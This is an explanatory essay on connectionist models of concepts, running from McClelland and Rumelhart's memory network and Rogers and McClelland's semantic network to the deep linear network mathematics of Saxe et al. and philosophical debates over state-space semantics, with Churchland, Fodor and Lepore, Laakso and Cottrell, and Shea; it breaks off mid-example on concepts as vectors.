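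Simple addition works here because the two name patterns do not interfere with each other. When patterns are more alike, it can mix them up. McClelland and Rumelhart therefore used an error-correcting rule, the *delta rule*:

*change in weight = S × (external input − internal input) × activity of the sending unit*

The external input is what the receiving unit gets from outside the network, the internal input is what it gets from the other units, and S scales the change in the weight. If the two inputs match, the weight stays the same. A dog with unexpected properties therefore changes the memory more than a dog with expected ones.

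Their own simulation had eight units for names and 16 for looks. Each dog in the park was a new random variation on one prototype, with a 20% chance of each visual element being reversed. Rover and another dog, Fido, each had a fixed look and their own name. After 50 rounds of training, the name "dog" brought back the prototype, and "Rover" and "Fido" brought back the right individuals, even though Rover's look differed from the prototype in only one element. In another simulation, the model learned the looks of dogs, cats and bagels without any names. Any part of a pattern that was unique to one of the three brought back the rest of that pattern.

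The model is also relevant to the dispute between prototype and exemplar theorists, because it can behave as either theory predicts. McClelland and Rumelhart simulated experiments by Bruce Whittlesea, in which people copied out strings of letters and then tried to identify strings that flashed briefly. When the training strings were few and fairly far from their prototype, people improved more on those strings than on new ones closer to the prototype (0.23 versus 0.19 per letter), and so did the model (0.29 versus 0.21 on its own scale). When the simulated training strings were closer to the prototype, the model did best on the prototype itself. An exemplar model could often make the same predictions, but it adds up memories when a question arises, whereas this model adds them up when it stores them. McClelland and Rumelhart point out that there was no evidence for separate storage, but their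 results do not rule it out.

The model has limits that matter for the property view. It can learn a set of patterns perfectly only if a weighted sum of the other units' activities predicts the input to each unit. More importantly, McClelland and Rumelhart chose the patterns themselves, and they listed getting the model to learn its own among the main problems still to solve. Hinton's network learned its own patterns a year later, though only for two small families.

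In a memory of this kind, the pattern for DOG exists only while it is active. The network stores the weights that recreate this pattern, not a list of the properties of dogs. Each dog encountered changes the weights a little, and the most recent dogs have the largest effect. A child who has just met three poodles may therefore recall dogs as having slightly curlier fur than the day before.

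## Why do some properties matter more than others?

People expect a refrigerator to be cold inside but hardly care whether it is white, though they expect a polar bear to be white. A prototype can give these properties different weights, but the weights don't explain why some properties matter more. Cue validity can be used to calculate the weights, but only if we already know which things belong to the category. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that people's beliefs about causes determine which properties matter. Connectionists later tried to show that a network can learn from experience alone which properties matter.

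### Zebras and barber poles

A zebra and a barber pole are very similar if we give enough weight to having stripes. Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, use this example to explain Murphy and Medin's objection to theories based on similarity. These theories hold that people group things by similarity, but similarity depends on how much weight each property gets, and the theories don't explain where the weights come from. Nor does one set of weights work for every kind of object. In an experiment by Jason Macario, children learned a new fact about an unfamiliar object and decided which other objects the fact applied to. They mostly relied on colour if they thought the objects were food and on shape if they thought the objects were toys. This looks circular, because a child has to know what kind of thing an object is to know which properties matter, but has to look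 at its properties to find out what kind it is.

Murphy and Medin propose that people have informal theories about how properties are connected. Wings, feathers and hollow bones matter for being a bird because people believe these help birds fly. On this view, now called the *theory theory* of concepts, a concept is part of a body of beliefs about causes, much as the concept of an electron is part of physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* attributes some of the theory's appeal to dissatisfaction with prototype theory, in which concepts adjust passively to new stimuli and people have little opportunity to revise them deliberately.

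The theory theory is compatible with the decomposition claim, since a theory of birds can include representations of feathers and wings. But it implies that a concept is more than a set of these representations, because a set does not specify that wings help to cause flight. The theory theory also challenges the stability claim. Susan Carey found that children's judgements about which living things share a biological property change greatly between the ages of four and ten. She explains this by proposing that younger children understand growth and eating in terms of what people want and think, and only later acquire a theory of biology that covers both animals and plants. If she is right, a child's concept of a living thing changes when the child's theory changes.

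### A bird that looks like an insect

In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips reported cases in which people's judgements of similarity differed from their judgements of category membership. In one, people considered a round object about three inches across, halfway in size between a US quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. The obvious reason is that pizzas vary in size and quarters do not. A person could know this from having seen many of both, so a theory in which people store the range of sizes can explain the result without any beliefs about causes. But someone who had seen only one quarter could give the same answer because they knew that a mint makes them all alike.

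Another of Rips's cases is harder to explain by what people have observed. *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm* (Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala, 2009) describes a story in which toxic waste changes a bird until it looks like an insect. The animal can still mate with other birds and have normal offspring. On average, participants rated it more likely to be a bird than an insect.

Frank Keil told children a similar story about a raccoon that ends up looking like a skunk. In one version it was wearing a costume, in another somebody had dyed it black and painted a stripe on its back, and in a third it had received an injection when young and grown up looking and smelling like a skunk. The children then saw a picture of a skunk and decided what the animal was. The youngest tended to say it was a skunk whichever version they had heard, while older children tended to say so only if the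 change seemed biological, as with the injection.

These results refute the idea that people go only by appearance, but they are compatible with some theories based on weighted properties. Having bird offspring is also a property, and a prototype could give it more weight than feathers and a beak combined. Such a theory would still have to explain why offspring matter so much. A popular answer is *psychological essentialism*, the hypothesis that people believe members of a natural kind share some hidden nature, even if they don't know what it is. Offspring would then matter as evidence of that nature. Essentialism doesn't fit every case, though. Barbara Malt found that whether people call a liquid "water" depends only partly on whether they believe it contains H2O; they don't call tea "water", for example.

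Pothos and colleagues also report that later studies failed to find properties that guarantee membership by themselves, and they tested another explanation, based on similarity. If an animal changes in small steps, each stage resembles the one before, which might lead people to think it is still the same kind of animal. Essentialism suggests the opposite for gradual change over generations, since new species evolve that way. Sixty-two students saw diagrams of imaginary space aliens whose features all changed, either at once or in two steps. The students were more likely to say that the aliens were still the same kind after two steps, as the similarity account predicts (p = 0.041, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time). With creatures from Earth, the results favoured essentialism. People may therefore rely on similarity when they know little about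 a kind of thing, and on beliefs about its nature when they know more.

### Properties that vary together

Rogers and McClelland set out to explain how a learner could find out which properties matter without starting from a theory. They used a network that David Rumelhart had designed as a successor to Hinton's family-tree network. It has an input unit for each of eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and one for each of four relations, "is a", "is", "can" and "has". The output units stand for attributes. For the input "canary can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

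The unit for an item feeds into a representation layer of eight units, where the network learns its own code for the item. This code and the relation feed into a hidden layer, which feeds into the attribute units. As in the family-tree network, nothing in the input makes a robin more like a canary than like a rose. Rogers and McClelland do not think single units in the representation layer stand for properties. To find out what the network has learned about canaries, one has to activate the canary unit and a relation and see which attributes the network produces.

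Training starts from small random weights, so all eight items have nearly the same code, and whatever the network learns about one item affects its answers about the others. Learning that a canary can move also makes the network more likely to predict that a robin and a salmon can move. Both can, so training on them pushes the weights in the same direction. Learning that a canary can sing makes the network more likely to predict that a salmon can sing. A salmon can't, so training on it reverses the change. Learning about shared properties therefore accumulates, while learning about properties peculiar to one animal largely cancels out.

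Properties matter more when they show what Rogers and McClelland call *coherent covariation*, meaning that they tend to be present in the same things and absent from the same things. Moving and having skin covary in this way, as do having roots and not moving. Back-propagation amplifies the effect. Error signals pass back through the weights, so properties that the network has begun to predict also have more influence on the codes in the representation layer.

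After 50 rounds of training, the codes for all eight items were still similar. After 100 rounds, the network had separated plants from animals, but the oak's code was closer to the rose's than to the pine's. After 150, it had separated trees from flowers too. Children learn to make distinctions in a similar order. When experimenters control for how alike things look, infants distinguish animals from furniture at seven to nine months, and birds from fish only later. Children do learn the word "dog" before "animal", but Rogers and McClelland argue that they can already make both distinctions by the time they learn to name things.

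Properties that many things share are also more frequent, so Rogers and McClelland ran another simulation to separate frequency from coherence. They invented 16 items with six properties each, and every property belonged to exactly four items. Half the properties came in fixed groups, so that items with property A also had B and C. The other half were assigned independently. Any property could have been used to group four items, but the network grouped them by the properties that occurred together, and it learned those properties much faster than the others.

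Rogers and McClelland addressed Macario's finding with a similar simulation. They arranged the training examples so that size distinguished trees from flowers and brightness distinguished birds from fish, while brightness varied freely among the plants and size among the animals. They then gave the network four new objects that differed in size and brightness. If the objects had roots, the network grouped them by size, and if they had skin, it grouped them by brightness. The network avoids the circularity that troubled Murphy and Medin because it gradually learns how to group the items and how to weight their properties at the same time.

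The same mechanism produces mistakes that seem to come from a theory. A larger version of the network predicted that a pine has leaves, because the other plants had them, even after training had indicated 150 times that it does not. It eventually corrected the error. Children who see a photograph of an echidna may say that it can move because it has feet, while agreeing that no feet are visible. They may be making the same kind of prediction, since an echidna has fur and eyes, which usually go with feet.

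The importance of a property in the network also depends on whether the question is about what a thing can do, has or is, and on how much the network has learned. Rogers and McClelland taught the network one of three nonsense facts about the maple, that it "can queem", "has queem" or "is queem". After 500 rounds of background training, the network extended all three mainly to the other plants. After 2,500 rounds, it extended "can queem" to all plants but "has queem" only to trees. The maple's code in the representation layer is the same for every question, but its code in the hidden layer changes with the question. Whether the network fits the stability claim therefore depends on which layer we take to contain the concept.

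Even the code in the representation layer can change radically as training continues. In a further simulation, superficial properties such as colour were part of every lesson, while the others appeared only in answer to the relevant question. At first the network grouped the rose, the robin and the salmon together because they are red. Later it grouped plants with plants and animals with animals, although the training had not changed. This shift resembles the reorganisation that Carey attributed to a new theory, and it shows that the properties a learner meets most often need not end up mattering most.

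### The mathematics of broad distinctions

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why this kind of learning proceeds in stages. The paper simplifies the network to an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, in which each unit passes on its weighted input without applying a threshold or a curve. The result, called a *deep linear network*, can compute only what a single layer of weights can, but it learns differently.

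The following table is adapted from their example, with 1 for having a property and 0 for lacking it.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, *singular value decomposition*, rewrites any such table M as a sum of simpler tables called *modes*. For property p and item i,

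*M(p, i) = s₁u₁(p)v₁(i) + s₂u₂(p)v₂(i) + …*

Each mode describes one distinction among the items. The numbers v(i) place the items on one side of the distinction or the other, the numbers u(p) show how strongly each property goes with each side, and s is the strength of the mode. The squares of the v's add up to 1, and so do the squares of the u's, so s alone measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

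In this example, we can find the strengths by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties. It shares two of them with the other item of its kind and one with each item of the other kind. The square of the first strength is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For the mode that contrasts animals with plants, the items of the other kind count negatively, so the squared strength is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The squared strength is 3 − 2 = 1 for the mode that contrasts the canary with the salmon and for the mode that contrasts the oak with the rose.

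Saxe and colleagues proved that if training starts from very small weights, a deep linear network learns a mode of strength s in a time of about

*t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)*

τ is a constant that depends on the size of the learning steps, and ε is both the strength each mode starts with and how close to its final strength it must come to count as learned. The logarithm changes slowly with s, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With a single layer of weights, the time is *τ × ln(s / ε)*, without the division by s. If ε is 0.01, the results are as follows.

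| Mode | v for canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength | Time, deep network | Time, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals against plants | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| Oak against rose | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The deep network learns the broad distinction well before the fine ones. A single-layer network learns them all at about the same time, and takes slightly longer over the strong modes only because they must reach larger final values.

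The modes also explain why the network makes temporary mistakes. The next table shows what each of the first three modes, once complete, contributes to the network's predictions about the salmon. It omits the fourth, which contributes nothing.

| Salmon | First mode | Second mode | Third mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Can move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
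| Can swim | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Can fly | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

If the network finished learning the second mode before it started on the third, it would give the salmon a value of 0.5 for flying, because half of the animals in its training data can fly. With ε at 0.01, the stages overlap, and the value rises only to about 0.3 before falling back to 0. A single-layer network never makes this kind of mistake, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

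For this small world, we can answer Murphy and Medin's question with the numbers u(p). On the distinction between animals and plants, moving has a weight of 0.58, flying has 0.29, and growing has zero because all four items grow. On the distinction between the canary and the salmon, moving has a weight of zero and flying has 0.71. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position v(i) on the relevant distinction, which is a weighted sum of its properties, as in a prototype. But here the whole table determines the weights and which items belong together, so nobody has to specify either in advance.

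They also calculated when a category is coherent enough for a network to learn it at all. Suppose an environment has Nₒ items and N_f properties, and a category consists of Kₒ of the items and K_f of the properties. Each of the category's properties occurs in each of its members with probability p, and everything else in the table occurs with probability q. The category's coherence is

*C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)*

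The network doesn't learn a category whose coherence, C, is 1 or less. With 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a C of about 1.26 if p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. The network can therefore learn this category even though its members often lack the category's properties.

The order in which the network learns distinctions depends on the data, as does any hierarchy in what it learns, so broad distinctions do not have to come first. If birds and fish differed enough from each other, the mode that separates them could be stronger than the one that separates animals from plants, and the network would learn it sooner. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) cites this analysis.

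### Who chose the properties?

The network learns which properties matter, but the modeller chooses the properties by supplying units such as "can fly" and "has roots", and this choice affects the result. If we replaced "can fly" in the table with taking off, gliding and landing, and "can swim" with three similar properties, the strength of the mode that contrasts the canary with the salmon would rise from 1 to 1.73. The deep network would learn this mode in 3.0τ instead of 4.6τ, although the animals would be the same. Covariation can therefore explain the weights only once something else has determined what counts as one property.

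Rogers and McClelland answer that the output units represent information that has already passed through the perceptual systems, which they accept evolution has shaped to pick out objects in three-dimensional space. That is reasonable for colour and movement, but less so for "can grow", which people can't see at a glance. The précis appeared with commentaries by other researchers. In their response, *A simple model from a powerful framework that spans levels of analysis* (2008), Rogers and McClelland argue that whether a simplification is useful or a serious flaw depends partly on what the model is for. Supplying the properties does no harm if the aim is to show that a general learning process can learn which ones matter, but it would be a serious flaw in an explanation of where properties come from.

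Theory theorists can also object that covariation is not causation. Light bones may enable birds to fly, or some third factor may produce both. The table of properties could be the same in either case, so a network trained only on the table could not tell which was true. Yet Keil's older children did distinguish between causes. The raccoon in a costume and the raccoon given an injection ended up looking the same, and only the story of how they came to look that way differed.

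Rogers and McClelland reply that causal knowledge does not need a special status. Properties with causal connections to others make events more predictable, so they tend to vary coherently with other properties, and the network therefore gives them more weight. To explain Keil's results, they propose a network whose representation of earlier events affects how it responds to the present one. Children have seen people put on costumes and take them off, and could learn from such sequences that the person underneath stays the same. Rogers and McClelland had not simulated this. The closest example they could cite was a network that Yuko Munakata and colleagues had trained on sequences in which one object hides another. To predict that the hidden object would reappear, the network learned to keep a representation of it while it was out of sight.

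Sequences of events also contain more information about causes than a table of properties does. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel showed children a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. The children then called other blocks blickets if they set off the machine, whatever their colour or size. Rogers and McClelland suggest that children have learned from batteries, keys and switches that the names of such things go with what they do more than with how they look. This explains why a causal property should have a large weight, but not how a child works out that the block caused the music and wasn't just there when it started.

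Critics also argued that connectionist models cannot represent abstract or relational structure at all. Rogers and McClelland call this a misconception, and their response included new simulations in which networks captured such structure. They object in turn that the theory theory does not explain how people store or learn theories. But they reject the idea that the network is the missing mechanism and that theory theorists were describing its behaviour all along. They argue that scientists state their theories openly and derive conclusions in steps that others can check, whereas the knowledge in a network's weights is not explicit in this way. They add that the reasons people give for their judgements are often not what produced those judgements, so a child who says that an animal can move "because it has feet" may not have reached the judgement that way.

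But this network learns slowly, whereas people can change their minds after a single explicit statement. Rogers and McClelland therefore assume that the brain has a second, faster system, based in the hippocampus, that stores individual facts and experiences. On their account, a child who hears that whales are not fish could remember the fact at once, but the slower system would only gradually come to represent whales as less similar to fish.

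## Is a pattern of activation still a set of properties?

In Rogers and McClelland's network, the maple had one pattern in the representation layer, but its pattern in the hidden layer changed with the question. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that a network may have no fixed pattern for a concept. If he is right, the stability claim is false of such networks, even if each pattern consists of features.

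### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Smolensky proposed finding a network's pattern for COFFEE by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. Whatever remains should represent the coffee. The table shows this subtraction with a few invented microfeatures, first for the cup and then for a can of ground coffee.

| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | COFFEE (cup) | Can with coffee | Can without coffee | COFFEE (can) |
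|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Porcelain with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown grains touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can have only the burnt smell in common, and the distance between them is √3, about 1.73. Tea in a cup, like coffee in a cup, is a hot brown liquid touching porcelain, but it lacks the burnt smell, so the distance between their patterns is only 1. Smolensky accepted that the patterns for coffee have no more than a family resemblance. But if coffee in a cup is closer to tea in a cup than to coffee in a can, something other than distance has to make both coffee patterns count as COFFEE.

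Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes a more extreme case, a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a sentence. After each word, the network copies the activities of its hidden units into a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next word. Each occurrence of "dog" therefore has its own pattern, which depends on the words before it. Elman found that the patterns for the same word still lay close together. In such a network, a word corresponds to a region of the space rather than a single point.

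Human concepts also seem to depend on context. In 1982 Lawrence Barsalou had people read a sentence about something and then decide as quickly as they could whether it had a certain property. They were faster to confirm that a basketball floats if the sentence was about using one as a life preserver. But they took about the same time to confirm that a skunk smells whether or not the sentence had anything to do with smell. So some properties seem to come to mind whenever people think of a thing, while others come to mind only in a suitable context.

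This is evidence against the strict stability claim, because the set of properties in use changes. It fits Machery's weaker version, on which a concept consists of the information people retrieve by default. It is also compatible with decomposition, since a different set of properties is still a set of properties. It does not show that what people store changes from one sentence to the next. The participants presumably already knew that basketballs float, and the sentence only brought it to mind. Similarly, the weights of a trained network can stay the same while its pattern of activity varies.

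Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 that we have to distinguish what COFFEE is made of from what it contributes to thoughts such as CUP WITH COFFEE. Someone who believes that the mind processes symbols can accept that COFFEE has HOT and BROWN as features, much as BACHELOR has UNMARRIED. But on that theory, COFFEE must be the same symbol in every thought that contains it. Someone who believes that there is coffee in the can and that coffee keeps people awake can infer that something in the can keeps people awake, but only because COFFEE means the same in both beliefs. If one belief contains the pattern from the can and the other contains the pattern from the cup, it is unclear what justifies the inference.

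This is a strong objection to identifying COFFEE with whatever is left after a subtraction. It is much weaker against the idea that people think of different properties of coffee in different contexts. A symbol theorist can accept that idea by distinguishing, as Shea does, between a concept and the information that goes with it.

### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland drew a more general theory from neural networks. In his *state-space semantics*, a concept is a position or region in the space of a network's possible activation vectors, and concepts have similar contents if they are close together. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss his example of a space for faces. Each face has a position on three axes, one of which is the width of the nose. Churchland thought that people's real space for faces probably has at least twenty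 dimensions. Even if we could distinguish only ten positions on each axis, three axes would be enough for 1,000 faces and twenty for 10²⁰.

The theory explains several findings that were problems for the classical view. A prototype is a point near the middle of a region, and typical members are close to it. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the theory can also explain why people identify a word faster after a related one, and why different people largely agree about which things are similar.

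Churchland could also point to networks that develop such spaces during training. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text, had no unit for vowels or for consonants. But when the researchers grouped its hidden-layer patterns by distance, the vowels formed one large group and the consonants another, with the sounds of "k" and hard "c" close together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distributed patterns may also avoid an old puzzle about symbols. If complex symbols get their meaning from simpler ones, something else has to give the simplest symbols theirs. A network has no simplest symbols, because each representation is a pattern over all the units. The similarities between patterns carry information about what they represent.

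### What do the axes stand for?

Fodor and Lepore think this only moves the puzzle to the axes. Closeness in the space for faces predicts which faces look alike only if the axes are suitable. If we replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the person it belongs to, the distances would no longer match people's judgements. Their criticism, which they first made in 1992, amounts to a dilemma:

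1. A position in a space has a content only relative to the axes of that space.
2. If the axes stand for properties, a concept is a list of properties with a degree for each, which is a version of the old property view.
3. If the axes do not stand for properties, or if two minds have different axes, nothing determines when two positions have the same or similar content.
4. So state-space semantics either returns to the property view or fails to explain how people can share concepts.

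The second step is hard to dispute. A traditional list of features is a space in which each axis has two values, 0 and 1, and a prototype theorist already measures similarity by adding up weighted matches. Fodor and Lepore add that the axes need contents of their own. If a concept is DOG partly because of its position on an axis for furriness, that axis cannot get its content from its relation to DOG, or the explanation would be circular. Churchland could say that the axis represents furriness because furry things cause activity along it. But then DOG could likewise represent dogs because dogs cause it, as atomists hold, and its position in the space would not be needed to fix its content.

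They support the third step by imagining two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ in one respect. One believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks, and the theory has no rule for how much this matters. It could matter a great deal. Suppose two people agree exactly about how hard, black and heavy rocks are, but one of them also has an axis for being alive and puts rocks higher on it than turtles. It would be strange to conclude that they have nearly the same concept of a rock because they agree on three axes out of four.

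Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content could replace sameness of content, even if we could measure similarity. Being in a deathbed coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. Imitation diamonds are made to resemble diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond doesn't want an imitation. This is a good argument against a theory that explains content by similarity alone. It doesn't refute a theory in which similarity explains how people sort and generalise, while something else determines what their concepts refer to.

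### Comparing networks by their distances

Laakso and Cottrell argue that two networks can represent things in the same way without having the same axes. They propose comparing the distances between points. In the invented example below, one network has two hidden units and the other has three.

| Colour sample | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.55) |
| Purple | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.30, 0.50, 0.95) |
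| Green | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.63, 0.37, 0.02) |
| **Distance from red to purple** | **0.3** | **0.6** |
| **Distance from red to green** | **0.4** | **0.8** |
| **Distance from purple to green** | **0.5** | **1.0** |

No unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other, but every distance in Y is twice the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Rotating or shifting either set of points would not change this correlation, although a rotation would change what each unit responds to.

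Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that classified 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They described the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" code consisted of 12 numbers between 0 and 1, giving a sample's measured intensity at different wavelengths.
- The "binary" code had the same 12 measurements as 96 binary digits.
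- The "Gaussian" code spread each measurement over several units, with the most activity in the units closest to its value.
- The "sequential" code gave only the sample's number in the list, so sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. For each network, they then calculated the distance between the hidden-layer patterns for every pair of the 627 samples, which gave 196,251 distances. These distances had correlations above 0.87 between networks with the same code. The correlations between networks with different codes were above 0.8 for the first three codes and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential code.

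The first three codes were already similar, which makes these figures less impressive. Distances between inputs correlated at nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian codes, and at about 0.6 between the binary code and either of those. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the others. Even that code contained some information about colour, because the list was sorted by colour and so neighbouring numbers usually belonged to the same category.

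In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93, whether they used the real code or a version of the sequential one. The hidden layers were not just copying the input, because their correlations with it averaged only 0.23 and 0.33. But the correlation between real-code and sequential-code networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. That may be right, but the evidence is still weakest for the comparison that matters most, between networks whose "senses" really differ.

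All the networks also learned the same five colour categories. A network that only separated the five colours would have short distances between samples of one colour and long distances between samples of different colours. Two such networks would show a substantial correlation even if they arranged the various reds quite differently. The method can therefore give a high score to networks that have little in common beyond the categories.

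Later work suggests that the result depends on the task. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to many new networks. Those that classified colours developed consistent structures that matched people's judgements about colour. In those that recognised faces, the relations between the categories could vary between networks and did not always reflect which faces people find similar. Colours may be a favourable case because the physical measurements and the five labels leave a network few sensible ways to arrange the colours.

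Neuroscientists now use a related technique, *representational similarity analysis*, to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it has produced contradictory findings, and show how these could arise if researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism from it. For example, if shape and texture are correlated in a set of photographs, two systems might arrange the photographs in the same way even though one relies on shape and the other on texture.

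### Does relational similarity answer the dilemma?

Churchland had welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's work, but Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a different question. The axes of a network's activation space are units, not the properties that form the axes of a semantic space. Finding similar states in networks of different sizes is therefore not the same as finding similar contents, just as we learn nothing about meaning from knowing how a valve and a transistor can both be amplifiers.

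Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, replies that this assumes each unit has its own content and that a pattern's content is built from the contents of its units. He proposes that the basic representations in a hidden layer are *clusters*, groups of points that lie close together. A cluster represents a property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. One of NETtalk's clusters would represent being a vowel. Networks of different sizes can have the same clusters, so adding a unit need not add a property. The account also allows for error, because if a new sample lands in the vowel cluster without being a vowel, the network has misrepresented it.

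On this account, the distances help to identify the representations but do not give them their contents. Laakso and Cottrell's method itself relies on more than distance. To compare two networks, they had to pair each point in one with the point in the other that the same colour sample had caused. Without this pairing, matching distances would show only that the two structures have the same shape, and a network trained on musical notes could in principle have that shape too.

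By 1998 Churchland had accepted that a point's content depends on both its position relative to other contentful points and its causal relations to the environment. Fodor and Lepore can ask again why the causal relations are not enough. The best answer is probably that the two explain different things. Causal relations to red things may determine that a state is about red, while its distance from other states explains why the network confuses red with purple more often than with green. Shea takes a similar view of reference, since on his account two clusters can have the same content even if their networks arrange them differently.

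Relational similarity therefore answers part of the dilemma, because it lets us compare networks without first matching their axes, which Fodor and Lepore had seemed to rule out. It is not a theory of content by itself, and it doesn't settle how much two people can disagree about rocks and still share the concept. It also gives us less reason to equate properties with units. If we can rotate a space without changing any distance in it, we have no particular reason to treat the units as the properties that make up a concept, though a property might still correspond to a direction or a region.

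### Beliefs without a place of their own

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1991) argued that distributed storage threatens something more basic than definitions. In everyday life, we explain what people do by their beliefs. Suppose that Alice believes her e-mail is waiting at the office and also believes her research assistant is there. Either belief could lead her to go, but it makes sense to ask which of them actually did. This requires each belief to be a distinct state with its own content and its own effects. The argument runs:

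1. Common sense assumes that beliefs are separate, meaningful states that cause behaviour.
2. In some connectionist models of memory, no such states exist.
3. So if these models are correct about people, there are no beliefs of the kind that common sense assumes.

To support the second premise, they trained one small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. They trained another on the same statements and one more, "fish have eggs". The second network had the same number of units and connections as the first, but its weights differed in many places. Most of the weights affected its answers to many statements, so nobody could identify the part that stored the fact about fish.

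As Stich notes, the philosopher Martin Davies made a parallel argument about concepts. Suppose that having the concept DOG means having one inner mechanism that is at work whenever a person recognises, talks about or draws conclusions about dogs. If people's brains have no such mechanism, then nobody has the concept DOG. This would be worse for the property view than losing definitions, because there would be no concept left for the properties to belong to.

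Andy Clark replied that common sense involves no assumption about inner mechanisms. On his view, having a concept means having a range of skills, whether one mechanism or many produce them. But Clark didn't want to credit a robot with concepts if it merely looked up the right responses in an enormous table, so he added that a thinker must be able to notice when it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes be conscious of thoughts that involve the concept. Stich objects that his cat probably couldn't notice such a mistake, although his family would certainly say the cat has beliefs. Stich also criticises both sides, himself included, for making claims about what ordinary people assume without any evidence from ordinary people.

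A more direct reply distinguishes the weights from the activity. In McClelland and Rumelhart's memory model, the same weights store facts about Rover and about dogs in general, but the words "Rover" and "dog" produce different patterns of activity. Each pattern is a distinct state with its own effects on the other units. Alice's two beliefs may be impossible to find while she is asleep, but one may become active in the morning without the other. Shea adds that the clusters researchers have found in hidden layers often correspond to familiar categories, such as vowels, rather than to properties that common sense would not recognise.

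This reply works better for passing thoughts than for lasting beliefs. People say that Alice believes Paris is in France even while she is thinking about her e-mail, and in a network that belief may be only a disposition to produce a certain pattern. But a disposition can be real without being located in a separate part of the system, just as a glass is fragile although no separate part of it is its fragility. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network does show that we cannot expect to find a stored concept by looking for a set of units or weights that hold its properties and nothing else.

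### Features computed when needed

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) accept that concepts are distributed patterns and try to account for features and definitions too. They propose that a concept is a vector, or point, in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions, and that the mind transforms this vector differently for different tasks. One transformation yields similarity judgements, another yields features, and another yields a definition in words.

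Features can come from a vector that doesn't list them. Suppose each animal is represented by a vector of two numbers, x and y, and that an animal has fur if x + y is greater than 1 and barks if x − y is greater than 0.5.

| Concept | Vector (x, y) | x + y | Has fur? | x − y | Barks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
| CAT | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.1 | Yes | −0.7 | No |
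| SALMON | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 | No | 0.1 | No |
| ROBIN | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | No | −0.1 | No |

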